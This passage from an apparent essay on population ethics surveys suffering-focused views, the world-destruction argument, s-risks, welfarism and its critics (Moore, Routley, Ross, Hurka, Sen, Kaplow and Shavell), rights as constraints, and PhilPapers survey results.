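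- **Strict negative utilitarianism.** The less suffering an outcome contains, the better it is. Happiness counts for nothing.
- **Lexical views.** Happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity.
- **Weighted views.** Happiness and suffering both go into the sum, but a unit of suffering counts for more, perhaps ten or a thousand times more.
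- **The procreation asymmetry.** Creating a life that is not worth living makes the world worse, but creating a happy life does not make it better.

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) imagines a future population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy and the other 10²⁴ live in extreme suffering. If the happy people have a wellbeing of 100 and the others −100, the total is about 10³⁴, so the total view strongly favours this future. Yet the number of people in agony would be over a hundred trillion times today's population. The table compares an empty future with this one and with one in which all 10³² people are happy apart from occasional headaches.

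| View | 10²⁴ people in extreme suffering | Only headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Better than empty | Better |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worse | Worse |
| Lexical view | Worse | Better |
| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much | Better | Better |
| Procreation asymmetry | Worse, or neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse |

The happy people outnumber those suffering by almost 100 million to one, so the weighted view would still favour this future even if suffering counted a million times as much as happiness. In a large enough future, that view leads to the opposite conclusion from the view that nothing can outweigh suffering, although the two sound similar at so high a weight.

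### Reasons for the priority

Vinding, a former classical utilitarian, starts from the urgency of suffering. If we walked past a house where someone was in torment, and we could end it at no risk to ourselves, hardly anything would seem more important than doing so. He also asks whether we would accept $100 if it meant that a stranger suffered an hour of the worst torture. Few of us would, and he thinks that if we refuse, we should also be willing to give up $100 to prevent the torture, since the outcomes are practically the same. This is a good argument for doing much more about extreme suffering. It doesn't show that happiness can never outweigh such suffering, since a total utilitarian would also turn down the $100.

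The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) gives an argument from consent, based on a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Some people would choose to die. Others would take the deal, but during that week they would almost certainly beg to be let out of it. Years later they might say it had been worth it, so their verdict depends on when we ask them.

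The case for priority is stronger when the person who suffers and the person who benefits are different. You might walk barefoot over hot sand because you want to swim in the sea. Now suppose you could use 10% of a supercomputer to create painful moments on hot sand and 90% to create happy moments of swimming, each separate, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. The mind that feels the hot sand never enjoys the swim, and the Center thinks it is much less obvious that this trade is worth making. Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons applies here too, since nobody compensates the one who suffers. But the pain in this example is mild, so if lack of compensation is what matters, even a headache could not be justified by other people's joy, and we end up with strict negative utilitarianism. Defending a lexical view therefore requires a further reason for treating severe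 pain differently.

Some writers in this tradition doubt that happiness has any value beyond the absence of suffering. Lukas Gloor describes a view he calls tranquilism, on which pleasure matters because it drives out cravings and discomfort, and a state without either is already perfect. The Center imagines 1,000 Buddhist monks meditating in flawless contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. You can't save them, but you could release a drug that would make them euphoric. Releasing it seems nice but not important, whereas turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony would obviously matter a great deal. However, many people would say the monks are already having one of the best experiences available. If so, the case shows only that improving a wonderful experience isn't urgent.

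Jamie Mayerfeld, who defends a duty to relieve suffering in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), appeals to a case from William James in which millions are happy on condition that one person lives in torment. Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, has the same structure. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) suspects that we react to the wrong done to the child. He imagines that she lives in a distant country and nobody benefits from her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy everything good in Omelas. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld reports that he still has his intuition after this kind of change. Because they disagree about a case designed to isolate the issue, the case gives only weak support to a lexical view.

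### A derivation of the lexical view, and the continuity objection

Mogensen also shows that a lexical view follows from two premises that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the whole addition a change for the worse.

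He assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that separability holds. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k slightly bad ones, three no worse than 3k, and so on, which contradicts the first premise. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, adding any group of happy people along with enough slightly bad lives makes the world worse. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding the same happy people along with one tortured person also makes the world worse.

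Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. A total utilitarian can reject the first premise, but must then say that enough lives slightly too bad to be worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Someone else might reject the second premise and say that the best lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable is a less effective reply. The argument then requires more tortured lives, but even ten billion would be a minute share of a population of 10³².

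The continuity objection challenges the first premise. Suppose one person suffers at an intensity of 100. It seems worse for a million people to suffer at 99 for just as long, and worse again for a trillion to suffer at 98. If every such step makes things worse, then after 99 steps an immense number of people suffer at an intensity of 1, and this must be worse than the original agony. A lexical theorist has to reject at least one of these steps. She might say that one person suffering at 80 is worse than any number suffering at 79, but it is hard to see how so small a difference in pain could matter so much, and we could make the steps smaller still.

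She could put the line at the point where a person would give up everything to make the pain stop. That point marks a real change in the person's attitude, unlike a number on a scale. But the change probably happens gradually, and at different intensities of pain for different people.

Mogensen also mentions Michael Huemer's objection that lexical theories lead to absurd conclusions however they handle risk. If every chance of torture outweighs every other good, we should give up all the happiness in the world to make one case of torture a trillionth less likely. If we ignore chances below one in a million, we can accept each of three independent risks of one in two million but must refuse the three as a package.

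### The world-destruction argument

The philosopher R. N. Smart gave the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Anyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little, so a ruler who wants to minimise suffering should use the weapon. Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in Swedish in 1955, as an objection to his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. Strictly, Smart's argument requires the death of every creature that can suffer, because killing only the humans might not reduce suffering overall, as Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

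In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that classical utilitarians face a parallel case. Suppose ten billion people live in a paradise without suffering, each with a wellbeing of 90. Someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with ten billion beings at 91. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right, since total wellbeing rises by ten billion. Negative utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer the replacement, and would forbid it if the new beings suffered at all. Dale Jamieson described this kind of replacement argument in 1984, but Knutsson observes that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they still cite Smart's argument.

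Knutsson finds it harder to accept killing for the classical utilitarian's reasons than for the negative utilitarian's. We sometimes excuse killing that prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, but hardly ever killing that makes room for happier people. A classical utilitarian could answer that her theory recommends killing everyone only when something better would follow, while a negative utilitarian would end a paradise to prevent one headache. Knutsson's response relies partly on his view that nothing in anyone's life is positively good. When he examines his own experiences, including his major accomplishments, he finds relief but nothing above neutral. Many people will say that some of their experiences are above neutral, and he concedes that this disagreement may be fundamental.

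His comparison works against utilitarians who use Smart's argument to defend their own theory, but not against someone who thinks that killing everyone is wrong whatever the consequences. But a suffering-focused view can include that prohibition too. Knutsson and Vinding describe views that combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy, and Vinding argues that reducing suffering requires cooperation and a firm commitment to non-violence. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid Smart's conclusion by basing the theory of value on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

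Adding rights answers the objection about killing, but the view could still imply that an empty world would be better than ours. Mogensen suggests that a lexical theorist might set the threshold so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever suffer that badly. But in a population of 10³², even a one-in-a-trillion chance per person gives an expected 10²⁰ such lives.

### Does the procreation asymmetry favour extinction?

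Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable. On this view, their misery counts against humanity continuing, but the happiness of the others does not count in favour of it, so extinction seems better.

This argument assumes that combining something bad with something neutral always makes the world worse, which Mogensen rejects. Suppose Ann exists alone at a wellbeing of 5. We could add Bob and Carl, either both at 1, or with Bob at −1 and Carl at 5. The second addition seems better than the first, because Carl gains four units and Bob loses only two. But on the asymmetry, leaving Ann alone is not better than the first addition, since both newcomers have lives worth living. So it can't be better than the second addition either, even though that addition includes a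 bad life. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding good lives can cancel out something bad.

This blocks the quick argument for extinction, but the example includes only a slightly bad life. To say the same about Vinding's future, we would have to think that gains to the happy majority could compensate for the agony of 10²⁴ people, which lexical theorists deny. Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Someone who values human survival for other reasons may be unable to call it better overall because it would add billions of neutral lives.

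### Infernotopia

A person can also give happiness a great deal of weight and still reach a pessimistic conclusion. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider someone who thinks there is a limit to how good the world can be, but not to how bad it can be. They describe a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the whole solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain.

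Suppose this infernotopia will happen if we do nothing, but we could use a new technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or make the infernotopia ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. That threshold seems roughly right. Enlarging any infernotopia would make it worse, and one ten times as large seems far worse, although a utopia ten times as large might not seem much better.

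Now suppose that a utopia in one star system is already close to the ceiling, which we set at 1, and that an infernotopia in one star system is worth −1. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, so the worst feasible future is worth about −10²². If p is the probability of that future, and every other future reaches the ceiling, the expected value of survival is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10²²

which is negative whenever p is greater than about one in 10²². Nobody could seriously claim to know that the chance is smaller than that, so on this view we should expect survival to be bad.

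MacAskill and Assadi use this as an objection to a ceiling on value without a floor, and it is a strong one. The ceiling was attractive partly because it stopped tiny chances of vast goods from dominating every decision, but without a floor, tiny chances of vast evils dominate instead. Adding a floor brings back the problem that extra suffering counts for little once things are bad enough. If goodness and badness are both unlimited, as on the total view, a one-in-10²² chance of hell no longer decides the choice by itself, which then depends on how likely and how large the good and bad futures are.

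### How people weigh happiness against suffering

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans what percentage of a world's 1,000 inhabitants would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. In one version of the question, happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture. Other versions used a scale from −100 to 100, and the last version specified that the good and bad experiences were equally intense.

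| Happiness and suffering in the world | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|
| Falling in love, torture | 76% |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% |
| Mild and explicitly equal in intensity | 62% |

The drop from 76% to 62% suggests that people demand so much happiness partly because they think torture is more intense than love. Any such difference may have an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes but can't gain as much in that time, so natural selection would have favoured intense pain more strongly than intense joy. MacAskill and Assadi think other kinds of mind might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

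Even the remaining asymmetry is uncertain. In the equal-intensity version, the most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say. Reinstein summarises two reviews of the study for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, points out that the question asked only how much happiness makes a world positive. People who require 62% happiness for that might also require 62% unhappiness before calling a world negative, which would mean they weigh happiness and unhappiness equally. The other reviewer objects that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's view.

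In another experiment, 157 people judged how adding one person would change a world of a million neutral people. They thought adding an extremely happy person made the world better by about as much as adding an extremely unhappy person made it worse, so they did not share the procreation asymmetry. An earlier survey by Dean Spears found that only 15% of participants thought a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to whether a couple should have the child.

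People may be more cautious when they have to act. Caviola and colleagues cite a pilot study in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. They may have held a lexical view about value, or they may have been unwilling to hurt someone.

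If we take the averages at face value, people give suffering between one and a half and three or four times as much weight as happiness. This is far below the weight of 100 million needed to reject Vinding's future, but it could still matter for a world like ours, where happiness and suffering are more closely balanced. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the global total becomes negative. This result depends heavily on which score we treat as neutral.

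### Whether humanity's expansion would be good on balance

In Vinding's example, nearly everyone is happy, but people dispute whether a real interstellar civilisation would be like that. Anthis (2022) sets out the arguments on each side in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*. Optimists can point to the long decline in violence, disease and poverty. People generally want good things for themselves, cooperation is often beneficial, and richer societies have more power to get what they want. If most future beings can protect their own interests, they should be able to escape lives that are bad for them.

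Pessimists reply that this progress has mainly helped humans. Factory farming grew along with our wealth, and the animals had no say in it. Future civilisations might create vast numbers of simple digital minds that are equally powerless. Anthis also lists threats to torture simulated minds, sadism, war games and scientific experiments as possible causes of suffering. Vinding cites arguments by Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres that space settlement would probably lead to continual war.

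Researchers call the worst outcomes s-risks, or suffering risks, meaning events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates deliberate harm from suffering that arises naturally or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Factory farming is a warning about side effects because it makes animals suffer without requiring any wish to hurt them. That no such wish is required also gives optimists some hope, because people might stop causing the suffering once they could get what they want without it.

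Even the present balance is hard to judge. Knutsson reports that, on a scale from −10 to 10, the economist Bailey Norwood rated the lives of chickens raised for meat at 3, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields rated them at −8. The United States alone produced nearly nine billion of these chickens in 2007. Wild animals are far more numerous, and many species produce thousands or millions of young, nearly all of which die early. If wild animals' lives are slightly bad, whether the world is good overall could depend on Mogensen's second premise, that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones.

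We also have to compare expansion with what would happen without it. Wild animals would keep suffering if humans died out, and another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same galaxies and treat their inhabitants better or worse than we would.

Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways. The result was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are one person's subjective judgments, the arguments overlap, and he warns readers to take the results with "golf balls of salt". They are a useful challenge to anyone who has assumed the future will be good without considering animals or digital minds, but they can't establish whether it will be.

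Anthis concludes that people who care about the long term should move some of their effort from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future. This would make sense even if the expected value of survival were slightly positive, because preventing extinction would then do little good.

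## Valuing knowledge, nature, justice and human continuity apart from wellbeing

Many people think things other than wellbeing can make one future better than another. A future could be better, in their view, because its people understand the universe, because forests survive in it, because people get what they deserve, or because humanity still exists. Others think only wellbeing can make a future better, though they may disagree about whether to fill the galaxies with happy people or leave them empty rather than risk a single life of torture.

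### The case for welfarism

Bramble gives two main reasons for welfarism. The first is that it explains Ng's view, which many people share, that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings. The second is that most things that seem obviously good, such as health, prosperity and peace, seem good mainly because they improve lives. Welfarism therefore accounts for many judgements with a single idea. Anyone who adds further values has to say how much each counts against the others.

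Ng argues that our other values depend on wellbeing more than we notice. He imagines one world where lying causes mistrust and hardship and everyone condemns it, and another where lying is like telling jokes and everyone approves of it. He then removes all pleasure, pain and memory of earlier times from both worlds, which makes them exactly alike. People from the first world would still call lying there wrong, while people from the second would still call it good. Ng thinks we can avoid this absurdity only by accepting his premise that nothing matters in a world without feelings. One group could be mistaken, but the example does show how easily we keep condemning something after removing our reason to.

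Other values can also look fetishistic. Simon Keller, whom Bramble quotes, thinks non-welfarists should hesitate when their view recommends making people worse off for the sake of something that does nobody any good. Bramble asks how you would feel if a scarce resource went to such a cause when it could have helped you or someone you love. The same complaint applies to the Saturation View's treatment of variety, and to looser forms of welfarism that consider it better for good people to flourish than for wicked people to. The complaint is weaker when nobody has to give anything up.

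### Unseen beauty and the last man

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagined two worlds, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and stipulated that nobody would ever see either. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. A welfarist can reply that we can't compare the two worlds without picturing them, so we react with the pleasure and disgust that the case is meant to exclude.

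Later in the same book, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of somebody appreciating beauty, and in *Ethics* (1912) he suggested that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling. Even on his earlier view, a civilisation would have far more reason to create people who enjoy beautiful things than to make empty galaxies beautiful.

Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, argued that nonhuman things can have value in themselves, including things that can't feel. In his best-known example, the last man to survive the collapse of civilisation sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach. There are no other humans left for him to harm. Routley thought that the last man acts wrongly, even if he kills painlessly, and that Western ethics could not explain why if it let people do whatever they liked provided they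 didn't harm others.

Welfarists can explain part of what seems wrong with the last man on Earth destroying nature. Animals have wellbeing too, and killing them painlessly deprives them of whatever good life they had left. To set this aside, suppose the last man burns down the last forest when the animals are already gone and no sentient creature will ever live on Earth again. A welfarist can say that we are judging his character, because a taste for destruction is dangerous in any ordinary world. We can test this by supposing that lightning starts the fire instead. If the loss of the forest still seems bad, his character can't be the explanation. If it doesn't, we were judging his character in the original case, and our reaction is little evidence about the value of trees.

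In *Non-Anthropocentrism?*, Lynch and Wells (1998) argue that environmental philosophers have mistaken aesthetic value for moral value. This might explain our reaction without giving trees any moral claims on us. But it isn't enough to defend welfarism, because a forest's beauty might still make the world better when nobody is there to enjoy it.

People who value nature for itself also disagree about which parts of it count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* considers humans, sentient animals, individual organisms and "holistic entities", which would include ecosystems. A welfarist can accept the first two. If every organism has value, a civilisation has some reason to spread plants and microbes to lifeless planets. If ecosystems have value as wholes, a civilisation has reason to preserve them despite the great suffering that predators and parasites cause, which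 a welfarist with enough technology might want to end. If untouched planets are valuable as they are, a civilisation should leave some resources unused, which Bostrom would count as waste.

### Desert and unjust distribution

W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) compares two universes with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe better. A formal welfarist, who looks only at the list of welfare levels, has to say the two universes are equally good.

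Bramble describes two replies. The first is that happiness is just as good when wicked people have it, and we think otherwise because we confuse the value of their happiness with the badness of their character. This works better for a single villain than for Ross's universes, which contain equal amounts of vice. The second is that wicked people can't really flourish. That may be true on some theories of wellbeing, but Ross's example is about pleasure, which a tyrant can plainly feel.

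Ng argues more generally that critics of welfarism mistake useful rules for ultimate values. Rewarding good behaviour usually encourages it, so we may still approve of the reward even when it has no further effects. If Ng is right, a civilisation that could make everyone happy without encouraging crime should include its worst criminals. Someone who believes people should get what they deserve might want to leave them out, even if including them made no one else worse off.

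A welfarist who gives extra weight to the badly off can object to inequality, but some injustices don't show up in welfare levels. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts Amartya Sen's example of a poor person with a wellbeing of 2 and a rich person with a wellbeing of 10. The government could tax the rich person to help the poor one, which would leave them at 8 and 6. Or it could let the poor person torture the rich one, and the sadistic pleasure would produce the same levels. A formal welfarist must say that the two policies have equally good results.

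R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that cases like this are far-fetched. He held that we learned our moral principles for situations we are likely to meet, in which cruelty harms its victims far more than it benefits anyone else. Chang replies that the pleasure need not be extraordinary if enough people share it, as when a huge majority persecutes a tiny minority. Hare's defence also conflicts with Ng's view that ultimate principles must apply in every conceivable case. A welfarist could instead deny that sadistic pleasure is good for the sadist. The two policies would then no longer produce the same welfare levels, but she would have built a moral judgement into her account of what is good for people.

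### Perfectionism

In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that the best life develops human nature to a high degree. He focuses on physical excellence and especially on using reason to understand the world and to carry out complex, far-reaching plans. Hurka treats this as an account of what makes a life good, which may differ from what is good for the person living it.

A perfectionist civilisation would try to understand physics and mathematics as deeply as possible and attempt projects that take centuries. It might refuse a drug that made everyone happier but less curious. A hedonist would object, but an objective list theorist might not, because she can say that knowledge is part of a person's wellbeing. She would then disagree with Hurka mostly about whether an achievement can make the world better without benefiting anybody.

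Ng denies that knowledge is good in itself. He imagines two peoples on planets light years apart, one rich and one poor, but both happy. If they learned of each other, the rich would be miserable because they couldn't help, and the poor because they had less. Ng concludes that this knowledge would be bad. But Hurka could agree that it would be bad on balance, since something good in itself can have terrible side effects. Ng replies that he would object even if the knowledge made people only slightly worse off overall, and would be indifferent if it left their happiness unchanged. A perfectionist would disagree, and would want a civilisation to learn how the universe began even if it would be just as happy not knowing.

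Ng also attacks a doctrine called perfectionism, under which one person at 1,000 and everyone else at 0 is better than everyone at 999. Its goal is for the best-off person to do as well as possible, so rejecting it doesn't refute Hurka. But Hurka's kind of perfectionist still has to say whether one Einstein is worth more than a million competent physicists.

### Keeping humanity going

Bramble imagines a generation that unanimously decides to be the last, because nobody in it wants children or wants humanity to continue. Their decision seems very bad, even though it isn't bad for them and there will be nobody after them to be harmed. A total utilitarian can say that the world loses the happiness their descendants would have had. Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick give reasons for humanity to continue that don't depend on adding up that happiness.

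In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody would die early, but Scheffler expects many people would lose interest in much of what they do. It would seem pointless to look for a cure that will take fifty years to find, and perhaps even to write a novel or study history. He concludes that much of what we value depends on our confidence that others will live after us.

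A welfarist can count this despair as a loss of wellbeing for the living. But it gives us less reason to care about the distant future than the near future, since few of us lose interest in our work because the Sun will eventually die. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds that we love humanity and value things that only our successors can keep alive, such as languages and sciences. The generation willing to be the last might therefore be making a mistake, because it would be abandoning things worth continuing even if it no longer cared about them.

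In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its capacities for thought, morality, art and science. He concludes that we should preserve humanity but don't have to create as many humans as we can. A population of ten billion on Earth could satisfy Frick, though Bostrom would regard it as a tiny fraction of what is possible.

Both views differ from welfarism on whether other beings could replace humanity without much loss. If humanity died out and equally happy aliens settled our part of the universe, a total utilitarian would see little long-term loss. Scheffler and Frick could see an enormous one, because the aliens wouldn't be continuing anything of ours. Their judgement seems right to many of us, but it may partly reflect favouritism towards our own species, and we can't tell from either view how much suffering would be worth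 enduring to keep humanity going.

### A theorem against other values

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, turned the worry about values that benefit nobody into a theorem. It applies to any rule that takes a complete description of the world and returns a number. Suppose the rule doesn't depend only on people's utilities, and that it meets a continuity condition, so that a small enough change in the amount of some good changes the score by as little as we like. The rule must then sometimes rank one outcome above another even though everyone strictly prefers the second. The proof is short:

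1. Since the rule uses something other than utilities, we can find two worlds, A and B, in which everyone is equally well off but A gets a higher score.
2. Give everyone in B a little more of a good they all want, and call the result B+. Everyone is now better off in B+ than in A.
3. By continuity, we can make the increase so small that B+ still scores less than A.

For example, suppose a rule adds up wellbeing and awards five extra points if a rainforest survives. Two people each have a wellbeing of 10 whether or not it survives, so outcome A, with the forest, scores 25 and outcome B, without it, scores 20. Outcome B+ is the same as B except that both people have a wellbeing of 11, so it scores 22. The rule ranks A above B+, although both people are better off in B+.

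Some defenders of the rainforest will accept this result. If something has value apart from wellbeing, it is presumably worth some loss of wellbeing, and the theorem shows that this loss could fall on everyone. If utility measures what people prefer, the conflict is also less common than it might seem. People who care about the forest will be less satisfied without it, so the rule can conflict with their unanimous preference only if it gives the forest more weight than they do. Large choices about the future also usually change who will exist, so we will rarely face two long-term futures that contain the same people, all of whom are better off in one of them. The theorem still holds, because it needs only one possible case.

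Chang rejects the continuity condition, which also rules out some purely welfarist views. Leximin, for example, gives priority to the worst-off person. It ranks (3, 9) above (3, 5) but (3.01, 5.01) above both, and would do so however small the improvement over (3, 5) was. Chang proposes a similar rule, which gives the Pareto principle absolute priority over fairness. Everyone has a right to the fairest available outcome, but they can waive it if they all prefer another. If we treat the rainforest as a requirement of fairness, this rule ranks A above B, and B+ above A.

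This has a drawback, which we can see by adding outcome C, in which the forest survives and the two people are at 4 and 15.

| Outcome | Rainforest | Wellbeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10, 10 | 25 |
| B+ | No | 11, 11 | 22 |
| C | Yes | 4, 15 | 24 |

If all three are available, A has the highest score, but both people prefer B+, so Chang's procedure ranks B+ first, A second and C last. If A isn't available, C has the highest score and the second person won't give it up for B+, so C comes first. Whether B+ is better than C therefore depends on whether A is available. Chang accepts this. It violates a condition related to one in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, but Chang thinks the violated condition is too restrictive. This dependence is awkward in a guide to the long-term future, because new technology keeps changing which outcomes are available.

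In a comment under the same title, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted that the theorem was valid but argued that it established less than welfarism as social choice theorists define it. That definition also requires the same rule to apply to every possible society, which follows only with further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but replied that this was irrelevant to their purpose, which was to criticise principles such as "the punishment should fit the crime". Under such principles, one of two legal systems can count as better for a single society even when everyone would be equally well off under both.

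### Sen's liberal paradox

Kaplow and Shavell's argument has little force against someone already willing to give up the Pareto principle. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argued that the principle conflicts with even a very weak form of liberty, such as the freedom to have pink walls or sleep on your belly even if most people would rather you didn't.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude doesn't want to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

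| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Lewd is free to choose his own reading, Lewd reading the book is better than nobody reading it. If Prude has the same freedom, nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. These rankings form a cycle, so every outcome is worse than one of the others.

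Sen concluded that we should sometimes set aside the Pareto principle, at least when people's agreement depends on meddling in each other's lives. Allan Gibbard preferred to let people trade their rights, so Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to. A liberal who believes in freedom of contract has no obvious reason to stop them. When two early critics denied that Sen's condition captured liberalism, Sen pointed out that they had not challenged the theorem itself.

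Gibbard's solution is attractive for two people who can sign a contract, though enforcing it would mean checking what Lewd reads in private. It helps less with future generations, who can't agree to waive anything. But Sen's example is only a problem for a Pareto principle about preferences. A Pareto principle about wellbeing need not rank Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it, because Prude might hate every page and be worse off than if Lewd had read it. A hedonist can therefore protect both people's freedom in this case without giving up Pareto.

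### Rights as constraints

Robert Nozick replied to Sen that rights shouldn't be part of the ranking at all. People settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society may use a ranking to choose among the remaining options. On this view, a civilisation could still try to maximise wellbeing or knowledge, but only by means that violate nobody's rights. This is different from minimising violations. Someone who wanted to minimise murders might have to commit one to prevent five others, whereas a constraint forbids her to commit that one.

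Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, point out that it would be strange to treat justice as a quantity over the very long term. Human extinction would perfectly achieve the aim of minimising injustice, while maximising justice might require creating as many justly treated people as possible. Neither seems to be what people mean by a just future.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls called justice the first virtue of institutions. He argued that a greater sum of advantages for the many can't make up for taking away the freedom of a few, and that we must reform or abolish unjust institutions however efficient they are. He thought each generation should save enough for its successors to establish and maintain just institutions, but that justice doesn't require further growth once these are secure. Like the sustainability targets that some climate economists use,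 this is a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

Ng thinks Rawls gives the worst-off absurdly high priority. He imagines a mother who can take her least fortunate child to a mountain resort, leaving her five children with wellbeing levels of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9, or stay at home, leaving them with 900, 900, 900, 900 and 8. No sane mother would go, even though the trip would make the worst-off child slightly better off. This is a good objection to ranking outcomes by the wellbeing of the worst-off person, but Rawls's principle is about how a society's main institutions distribute things like income and opportunity after they have secured everyone's basic liberties.

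Ng's example about rights is harder to answer. The Devil offers everyone on Earth ten more years of life in return for becoming sterile, and everyone accepts. If freedom of contract is absolute, we must let humanity die out within about a century. He argues that anyone who would step in to prevent this has stopped treating the right as independent of welfare. That doesn't follow, because a right can matter for its own sake and still give way when enough is at stake. Nozick himself left open whether rights might yield to prevent "catastrophic moral horrors".

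But once we allow exceptions, we have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt discuss Bostrom's suggestion that if anyone with a chemistry degree could make a pathogen capable of wiping out humanity, we might need cameras tracking everybody's movements. Someone who counts every future life that extinction would prevent might accept such surveillance to remove a very small risk, while someone who thinks rights can be overridden only to prevent likely disasters would refuse. Barrett and Schmidt add that longtermists have their own reasons to protect freedom, since a free society is less likely to make its mistakes permanent.

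Justice alone doesn't explain what would be wrong with the Devil's bargain. The people who sign it all consent, and as Barrett and Schmidt observe, it is hard to say whom we have treated unjustly if nobody comes to exist. To object, we need to appeal to the happiness that future people would have had, or to something like Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving.

### What philosophers believe

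The 2020 PhilPapers survey covered many of these disputes. Of the 7,685 academic philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. The table gives the share of respondents to each question who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one view.

| Question | Most popular | Second | Third | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Objective list, 53.2% | Desire satisfaction, 18.6% | Hedonism, 12.7% | 20.1% |
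| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% | Consequentialism, 30.6% | 18.2% |

Deontology is the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, and consequentialism is the view that only results matter. The figures for normative ethics fall to 25.0%, 19.7% and 21.4% when only respondents who chose a single view are counted. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, so respondents may not be typical of the profession, but the survey is good evidence that specialists are far from agreeing on how we should act.

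The survey had no question about welfarism, and the popularity of objective list theories doesn't count against it. A welfarist can think knowledge and friendship are good for people, and so want a civilisation full of both. The survey counts much more strongly against hedonism. Only 13.3% of respondents said they would enter Nozick's experience machine, which would give them whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and 76.9% said they would not.

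On environmental ethics, 50.7% of the philosophers surveyed favoured a non-anthropocentric view, which gives moral weight to more than humans, and 42.2% favoured an anthropocentric one. But a welfarist who cares about animals could also choose the non-anthropocentric view, so we can't tell how many of these philosophers would object to burning the last forest once the animals had gone.

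## Discounted welfare and sustainability in climate policy

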